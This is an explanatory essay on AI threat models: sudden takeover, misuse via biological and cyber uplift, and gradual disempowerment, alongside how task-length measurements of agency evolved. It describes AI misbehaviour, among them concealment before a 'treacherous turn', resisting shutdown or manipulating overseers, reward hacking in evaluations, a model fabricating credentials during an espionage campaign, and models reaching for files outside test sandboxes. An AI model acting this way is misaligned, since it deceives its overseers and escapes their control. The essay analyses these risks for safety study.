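# How the late arrival of capable AI agents changed which AI dangers received attention

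## The takeover scenario and the language models that arrived instead

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence organise much of their work around threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to serious harm, including who or what acts and which capabilities the actor needs. In the 2000s and 2010s the best-known one was sudden takeover, in which a single AI system, or copies of it, quickly seizes decisive power against human wishes. Three others later received more attention. Misuse is harm that a person intends and carries out with the help of an AI system. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without anyone seizing power. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, is mainly a way for other dangers to arrive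 sooner rather than a harm in itself.

Emphasis means the share of attention, rules, testing and money that a threat model receives. A government could spend most of its testing budget on biological misuse because it knows how to test for that, even if its own advisers think takeover is more likely. So a change in emphasis doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind about how likely a threat is.

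This change coincided with AI abilities arriving in an odd order. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could converse fluently and answer questions on almost any subject years before they could carry out long tasks on their own. In those years they had little agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in the world, correcting errors, without much human help. This order mattered because a sudden takeover depends heavily on agency.

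### The scenario as a chain

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the prevention of a catastrophe from such an explosion as the aim of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. Two works gave the scenario its standard form. One is a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a volume on global catastrophic risks and that came out as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stripped down, the scenario has four links:

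1. People build a system that pursues goals.
2. Its capabilities grow so fast that no rival system and no institution keeps up.
3. While people could still stop it, it hides what it is after.
4. Once it is strong enough to win, it acts.

The argument that a goal-directed system would be dangerous rests on two claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that very different goals require the same intermediate steps. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier listed such steps as self-preservation, self-improvement, resistance to goal changes and resource acquisition. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system told to make one million paperclips and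 then shut down. It makes them but can never be quite certain of its count, so it keeps recounting. Each recount slightly raises the probability of success, and the system eventually turns the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

An off switch does not obviously help. Burden reports an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of a system with a shutdown button. A system that values shutdown too little resists it, while one that values it too much manipulates its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers tune its values to make it indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever a gamble does not turn out very well.

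All of this assumes a system that maximises something, and Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously do that. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow re-examined Bostrom's claims in 2024 and found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but no good case that catastrophe is the default. Whoever is right, this link in the argument depends entirely on agency, because nothing in the paperclip story goes wrong unless the system persistently pursues a goal.

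Rapid capability gain only sometimes requires an AI to have agency. Yudkowsky expected a jump over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In what he called the default scenario, the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power, so everyone's future would depend mainly on what that system was like. A system that improves itself needs agency, because research is a long task with many failures along the way, but human engineers can improve a system without agency by training a bigger model. An agent also might not want to improve itself. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay, argued in 2024 that a rational AI has the same reason to hesitate over building its successor that people have over building AI, since it could not guarantee that the successor would share its goals.

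Knowledge matters most for concealment. Bostrom calls the moment when concealment ends the treacherous turn. Until then, a weak system behaves well because that is how it becomes strong. Yudkowsky later imagined a period in which an AI hides every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%. To do that, a system must know what its overseers look for, and one trained on a lot of text may know this. But it also needs an aim that outlasts a single conversation. A chatbot that forgets everything when a conversation ends can lie, but it has little reason to wait for a better opportunity unless training has left the same aim in every copy of it.

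Decisive action needs both knowledge and agency. Yudkowsky's usual example was molecular nanotechnology, which an AI system might develop by ordering custom proteins over the internet. The system would need knowledge to choose the proteins. It would need agency to place the orders, respond when the first batch failed and avoid being noticed, and it would have to keep this up for far longer than any AI system of 2008 or 2014 could. Every step in the takeover scenario therefore requires agency, though three also require a lot of knowledge. A person could supply the missing agency, but the threat model would then be misuse.

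### Game players and text predictors

In the late 2010s, AI seemed to be heading toward the takeover scenario. The leading systems used reinforcement learning, in which designers reward certain outcomes and the system learns by trial and error which actions produce them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, and OpenAI Five beat the world champion team at the video game Dota 2. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, describes such systems as "pushing inexorably towards victory no matter how the opponent tries to stop them".

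A game-playing system like AlphaGo matches the first step of the takeover scenario and, on a small scale, the last. It has an explicit objective and acts over many moves to reach it against resistance, and a signal for winning contains no information about what people value. But AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, has no representation of anything outside the game, such as electricity, money, or the people who could unplug it. An optimist could conclude that such a system would never act beyond the game, while a pessimist could reply that the same training in a richer environment would produce something very like Bostrom's machine, and that nobody knew how to write human values into the reward.

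Language models reversed this. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Ord estimates the amount at something like a trillion words, a lot of it fiction, which he describes as people doing things to other people, with judgments attached. A model can't predict such text well without picking up some chemistry, some contract law, and a fair idea of what people consider cruel. Ord concludes that these systems have plenty of information about ethics, and that the open problem now is to make them care about it.

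The training target differs too. A Go system gets its reward at the end of the game, so training strengthens the long sequence of moves that led to the reward. Pre-training instead scores a language model's prediction of each word in an existing text. The predictions don't change the text, so there is no opponent, no environment that reacts and no distant reward to plan for. The resulting system can describe plans, which are common in its training text, without being able to carry them out. Ord calls such models "not (inherently) agents" and thinks the classical scenario does not directly apply to them.

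Language models also cast doubt on the rapid-gain link. Yudkowsky had expected AI to shoot past the human range because he saw nothing special about that range for a machine. But the human range is special for a system that learns from human writing, because it is the level of the training material. Ord thought that capabilities might climb quickly to about that level and then flatten, or at least slow, until somebody found a new approach.

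Engineers can still make an agent out of a language model by wrapping it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, feeds the results back and prompts it for the next step. Early attempts mostly disappointed, in good part because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes the 100-step task about 37% of the time. Long tasks depend on reliability at each step and on the ability to notice and undo errors, and fluent conversation is little evidence of either.

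Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 changed the training again. They begin as ordinary language models, then go through a second phase in which reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check. AI Frontiers likens this phase to the method behind AlphaZero and warns that it may cause the human-like goals a model acquires by imitation to drift. The language models of 2020 to 2023 differed sharply from game-playing systems, but for those of 2025 the difference depends on how much of their training is imitation and how much is reinforcement learning.

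### How long a task a model can finish

The most widely used gauge of agency is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has roughly the form

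p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the formula gives one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It is not the time for which an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Status of the figure |
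|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes | January 2026 table |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 table |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.6 hours | January 2026 table |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours | January 2026 table |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | after the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | at the edge of the task suite |
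| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a human working week | new suite, press account |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The rows for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so they are probably a little high.

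A bigger worry is that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours illegitimate. Much of that is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

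On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The table's figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so that row is best read as an order of magnitude. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

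Figures from real work are lower still. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

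Part of that gap is a matter of definition. METR's human times are those of a skilled newcomer to a project, and Naam grants that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, a large gap of three or four times remains. The level of the series is therefore doubtful, perhaps badly so, but its direction is clear, since OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46%.

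The rough trend in the length of tasks that AI models could complete is enough to date the change in emphasis. During the debate that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the best models failed at most tasks longer than a few minutes. They did not have an even chance of completing an hour-long software task until early 2025. By July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the best models could handle tasks too long for METR's test suite to measure. Even close observers were slow to adjust. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the task length at which models had even odds of success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By 5 March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

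The chance of a sudden takeover can be written as the product of four probabilities: that sufficiently agentic systems come to exist, that rapid gain follows if they do, that it is concealed given both, and that the decisive move succeeds given all the rest. In 2023 the first condition plainly did not hold yet, which lowers the product for 2024 and 2025. The effect on the product over the whole future is much less clear. The missing capability may never arrive or may only be late, and someone who never expected early agents has learned nothing from their absence. What people do in the extra years can also change the other factors. The late arrival of a capability that a danger requires therefore doesn't settle whether people should judge the danger less likely, expect it later, or do neither.

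## Misuse: the model supplies knowledge and a person acts

Misuse, unlike a sudden takeover, doesn't require AI systems that can act on their own, because a person can do the acting. Someone who wants to cause harm already has a goal, the persistence to pursue it for months and the ability to act physically, which is roughly what the language models of 2023 lacked. That person usually lacks expert knowledge, which the models had in abundance. So the people who put misuse first didn't expect the odd order in which AI abilities had arrived, with knowledge before agency, to delay the danger.

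Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually can't do it on that scale. There are exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that a model able to coach an average person through the work would make such cases more common.

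Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection the mismatch gives. Suppose that, of a billion adults, one in a million would commit mass murder given the means and one in ten thousand has the skill. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If a model supplies the skill to everyone, the number rises to 1,000. Nobody knows the real figures, but the argument depends only on the skill being scarce and a model being able to supply it. Most of the dispute is about whether a model can, which is an empirical question.

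### Catastrophe without agency

Amodei's argument concerns loners and terrorists, but a more general version applies to any actor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses AI takeover by looking for three properties in a system: advanced capability at tasks that bring power, such as research and persuasion; the ability to make and carry out plans; and strategic awareness, an accurate picture of what gaining power over people would involve. But a single AI system need not have all three to be dangerous, because the people using it can supply the planning and awareness.

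A version of Bostrom's paperclip machine that could not plan might still solve any engineering problem someone gave it. An owner who wanted power could write the plan, make the decisions that needed judgment, hide the operation and add more copies as it grew. For everyone except the owner, the outcome would be much the same as in Bostrom's scenario. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, is a modest precedent, since the code had no goals of its own and people spent years planning the operation. If this is right, the danger begins when models become capable enough to solve such problems, which may be years before they can act as agents.

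Misuse still requires an agent, but the agent is the machine's owner. A catastrophe that people direct could come earlier than an AI takeover, but it would also be easier to notice and slower to grow, because a person can direct only so many systems at once, has to talk to accomplices and buy supplies, and can go to prison.

The argument also assumes a more capable AI than it first seems to. Advanced capability, in Carlsmith's sense, means beating the best people at the tasks in question, and a chatbot that answers virology questions well falls far short of that. The argument's logic holds, because catastrophe doesn't require the AI itself to be an agent. That doesn't settle whether the models of 2023 or 2025 were capable enough for anyone to do much harm with them.

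In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin counts as misuse any catastrophe that results from human decisions about AI, including wars and permanent dictatorships. He ranks war as the biggest threat overall, but biological weapons and cyberattacks worry him most in the near term because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to acquire. He says his scores rest on intuition, but most of the evidence also concerns those two near-term dangers.

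### From intent to harm

An attack has four links. Someone intends it, learns how to do it, carries it out, and causes harm on the scale they had in mind. Write the chance that a given person ends up causing a catastrophe as

i × k × e × h

for intent, knowledge, execution and harm, with each factor conditional on the ones before it. A model that raises k fivefold raises the whole product fivefold, even if e is tiny, which is why people who fear misuse take little comfort from the thought that most plots would fail. But k can't exceed 1. Where a determined person could have learned the material anyway, a model that explains it has little to add. Hence the usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools available, such as a search engine.

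A chatbot does little to give someone the intent to attack, and Amodei says the best objection to his own view is that people with murderous motives may not choose biology. An attacker could become infected, the weapon is hard to aim, it doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many violent people have, and the work takes months of patience. He replies that motives can change, that terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers did prepare for a long time, and that an attack only has to happen once. Still, he would bet against one happening as soon as it is widely possible. The need for patience weakens his argument more than he allows. The attacker would have to be persistent enough to follow a model's instructions for months, yet unable to acquire the skill any other way. Such people surely exist, but they are a much smaller group than everyone with a grudge.

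Of the things a person needs to cause harm, a good model helps most with knowledge. In a post for METR (2026), a biosecurity researcher recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can also pass knowledge on to novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so the novices weren't using all the knowledge available to them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

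Once a contagious pathogen is released, the harm it causes depends little on AI. It spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment need large numbers of people to organise quickly, so Amodei expects defence to lag behind attack. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because they are less likely to kill people and good defences might keep up with them.

The remaining step is execution, in which a person has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and notice when something has gone wrong. Sceptics have long expected the difficulty of this step to prevent misuse.

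### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a working laboratory. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core.

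Four of the 77 people with models completed the core (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either, though the group with models did better on four of the five. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Heavier use of the models did not predict success at that task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

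The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with AI help was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from a slight handicap to more than a doubling. The pooled analysis was chosen after the fact, which is a reason to trust it less than the headline comparison, but the headline comparison includes hardly any successes.

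| Outcome for novices | With a model ÷ without | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology problems at a computer | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | Zhang |
| Completing the three core laboratory tasks, raw | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Hong and colleagues |
| Completing the three core laboratory tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Hong and colleagues |
| Succeeding at a typical laboratory task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Hong and colleagues |

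The table suggests that the models helped with knowledge and that manual skill was the bottleneck. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also suggests that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. But the trial's own records complicate this reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one core task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56, however, had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and the success rate measured against that group is 41% (12 of 29).

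Much of the failure therefore happened at a step that people do at a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. The 41% may make the hands-on step look easier than it is, since the participants who chose correctly may have been the more able ones. Even so, better models can fix wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that people overrate the manual barrier too. It separates routine techniques, which a novice can learn in weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years, and argues that some dangerous work needs only the former. The trial partly supports this, since cell culture went better than expected in both groups, although the organisers had thought it would be hard because it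 depends on practised technique.

Forecasters expect the risk of an outbreak to rise less than laboratory skill does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift in skill. That is a large increase in the likelihood of a very bad outcome, but it also implies that much of the difficulty, or much of the existing risk, lies in steps other than laboratory work.

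### What the developers concluded

In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for biological and chemical weapons. Its policy required these protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic could no longer show this, though it hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed the protections. Amodei has since written that the company's mid-2025 measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. By 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could guide someone with a science degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

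In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had still not crossed a higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In two exercises, 27 of 32 expert participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgment but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it.

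All this is compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues asked whether the evidence shows that models help novices finish the work, while the question under Anthropic's rule was whether the evidence rules out dangerous help. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 does neither. It includes a doubling and ends only a little short of a tripling.

The trial measured the average novice in mid-2025, and its paper cautions against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Developers also have to consider the most capable customer they might have, using next year's model. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). These were trained researchers, who have less difficulty than novices in putting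 knowledge into practice. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies such researchers' expertise rather than replacing it (cited from The Guardian by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*). The same coverage notes that legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so intent is hard to judge from a request.

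### When the model also acts

By autumn 2025, models were also doing some of the acting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it extracted, stopping at a few points for a human operator to approve the next step. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

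In the report's sample timings, one to four hours of work by the model required two to ten minutes from a person, and two to six hours of data extraction required five to twenty minutes. That is roughly 20 hours of machine work for each hour of human attention. Limited human attention was supposed to be one reason to worry less about catastrophes in which the AI does not act as an agent, and in this case that limit was weakening.

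Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions in the campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. The account also comes from one company, which sells the model and could see only that model's part of the operation. Even so, it shows that an agentic model reduces the work people must do to carry out an attack, while a person still supplies the intent. By September 2026, even lone individuals could mount attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

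Something similar is starting in biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work by themselves, which lets more people use specialised tools and lets experts try far more designs. Developers have begun to test for this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model can carry out alone. Misuse came first among AI dangers because it did not require agents, but agents make it worse.

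### Is misuse really a separate threat?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (October 2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that better agents would blur the line between misuse and misalignment. Misusing an agent mostly means telling it to go and do something. After that, he wrote, events look much as they would if a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers never intended, had decided to do the same thing. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubted that it was the right place to divide threats.

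Ngo finds that the technical work on misuse and misalignment also overlaps. Monitoring what an AI does requires much the same tools as monitoring what its users do. Looking for a model that will suddenly turn on its developers resembles looking for a planted backdoor, since in both cases some rare input changes the model's behaviour completely. For policy, he thinks the identity of the actor matters more than whether it is human. Releasing models openly looks reckless if the feared attacker is a terrorist, but if it is a state, which will have the models anyway, open release might on balance help the defenders. Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and would often leave open who is in charge of it.

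But some safeguards depend on that first step. Anthropic sells its November 2026 model in two versions, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. The widely available version blocks most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work, while verified organisations can apply for a more permissive one. Verifying customers makes sense only if the danger comes from them, since a model with bad aims of its own would still have them when a verified hospital used it. To look for such aims, Anthropic ran a separate test with no malicious user, counting how often the model tried to access files or credentials outside a deliberately weakened test environment. The new model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

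Other safeguards apply whether a person or an AI is acting. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the research organisation RAND recommends combining restricted access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Deterrence works only if the actor fears punishment, but a company that screens orders for genetic material can stop a dangerous order no matter who placed it. This screening could be improved, as 36 of 38 suppliers in a study Amodei cites filled a test order that proper screening should have caught.

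Ngo is therefore right about monitoring and about much of the physical supply chain. But the distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters for what developers try to build. A perfectly obedient model would solve misalignment, but it would also be an ideal tool for misuse. A model that refuses bad orders needs some standard of its own for judging which orders are bad. The espionage campaign involved a little of both problems, because the operators misused Claude and Claude's invented results hindered them.

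## Gradual disempowerment: human influence lost without a seizure of power

In gradual disempowerment, people hand work and decisions to AI systems because each handover makes sense on its own, and they end up with little say over how their societies develop. Unlike misuse or sudden takeover, this involves no person or AI seeking power or trying to do harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the argument most fully.

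### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly produce things people want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but the institutions also depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most production follows what workers want to buy. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An ideology needs believers, and one that ruins them tends to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

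AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. A system that can do both leaves people with fewer tasks to move to. As wages shrink, the part of the economy that serves wage earners shrinks too.

Competition pushes employers and governments to replace people with AI, even if nobody wants humans to lose influence. A company that requires human approval for every decision is slower and more expensive to run than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its neighbours. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. As people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, employers have fewer people to hire.

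Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another. Institutions can correct each other, as when the state regulates companies or public opinion restrains the state, but they can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes, and a company that profits from automation can likewise spend some of the profit on lobbying for more automation.

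In the milder outcome, people keep getting richer but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Dependence on machines alone doesn't amount to either outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it.

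### A state that stops needing its workers

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from workers, and spends 15 on schools, courts and health care. Without those services, workers would produce a quarter less and revenue would fall by 20, so even a ruler who cares only about money would keep funding the services. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education under autocratic governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.

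If AI systems replace most of the workers, revenue from workers falls to 10, while taxes on AI profits bring in 990. Cutting the services would then lose the government 2.5 and save it 15, so it no longer has a financial reason to look after its citizens. This happens because revenue from workers fell in absolute terms. If the taxes on AI profits had been added to the original 80, cutting the services would still lose 20 and save 15, however small the workers' share of revenue had become. On this account, the government loses its incentive only when AI replaces human work rather than adding to it.

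The figures also show a gap in the argument. The services now cost 1.5% of the government's revenue, so it can easily afford them even though it doesn't need them. Whether it keeps paying for them depends on what the people in charge want and whether anyone can force them. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost much of what made their votes hard to ignore. A strike by every worker would once have stopped 80% of revenue and would now stop 1%. Replacing human soldiers with automated ones might also remove the chance that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A generous basic income would solve the economic problem, but the citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, which gives the state power over them.

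The closest real cases are rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income and are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. Neither case is a clean test, because Norway still taxes its workers heavily and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

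### An idea older than ChatGPT

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* (2019) three years after AlphaGo's victory and more than three years before ChatGPT. He thought AI catastrophe would probably not look like a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. The first half of his post starts by observing that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. For example, a campaign can test messages to find one that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to learn whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

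Machine learning widens this gap. Police forces become very good at reducing reported crime, whether by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and companies become very good at showing a profit. For a while people notice the failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to fix without more of the same optimisation. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he expects that while it happens, educated people will disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

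In the main story of Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that automates management. The most automated companies trade with each other faster than any human-run business can, and they grow into a self-sufficient "production web". People enjoy very cheap goods and can't prove in court that anything is harming them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

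Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another, engineers do, and in the third, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competitive pressure drives the process whichever company takes a given step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI won't stop the process.

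In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two sides of this contrast "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is one overwhelming event, which is how Ord and most other writers had defined existential catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, until they pass a critical threshold. In her account, some trigger then sends the weakened society into irreversible collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may go on working very well but no longer for people.

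Weak language-model agents can't have produced this idea, because it was in circulation by 2019. A survey of researchers already covered such slow scenarios by June 2021, and Kulveit and colleagues trace a related worry back to Bostrom in 2002. Christiano's story depended on AI spreading widely through society while it was still improving, and he wrote that very fast progress would make the stereotyped takeover more likely again. Language models may have made such a spread easier to believe in, since hundreds of millions of people were using them while they were still poor at long tasks. That could help to explain why the idea gained a larger audience after 2022.

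### Replacement requires agents, though not scheming ones

Kulveit and colleagues write that the process need not involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". They are right that no AI system has to want power, but they understate the abilities required. A chatbot that can explain tax law makes a bookkeeper faster, but her employer can dismiss her only when software has the agency to close the accounts every month, chase missing invoices and correct its own mistakes. AI that only supplies knowledge can contribute to misuse because a person does the rest, but gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing people.

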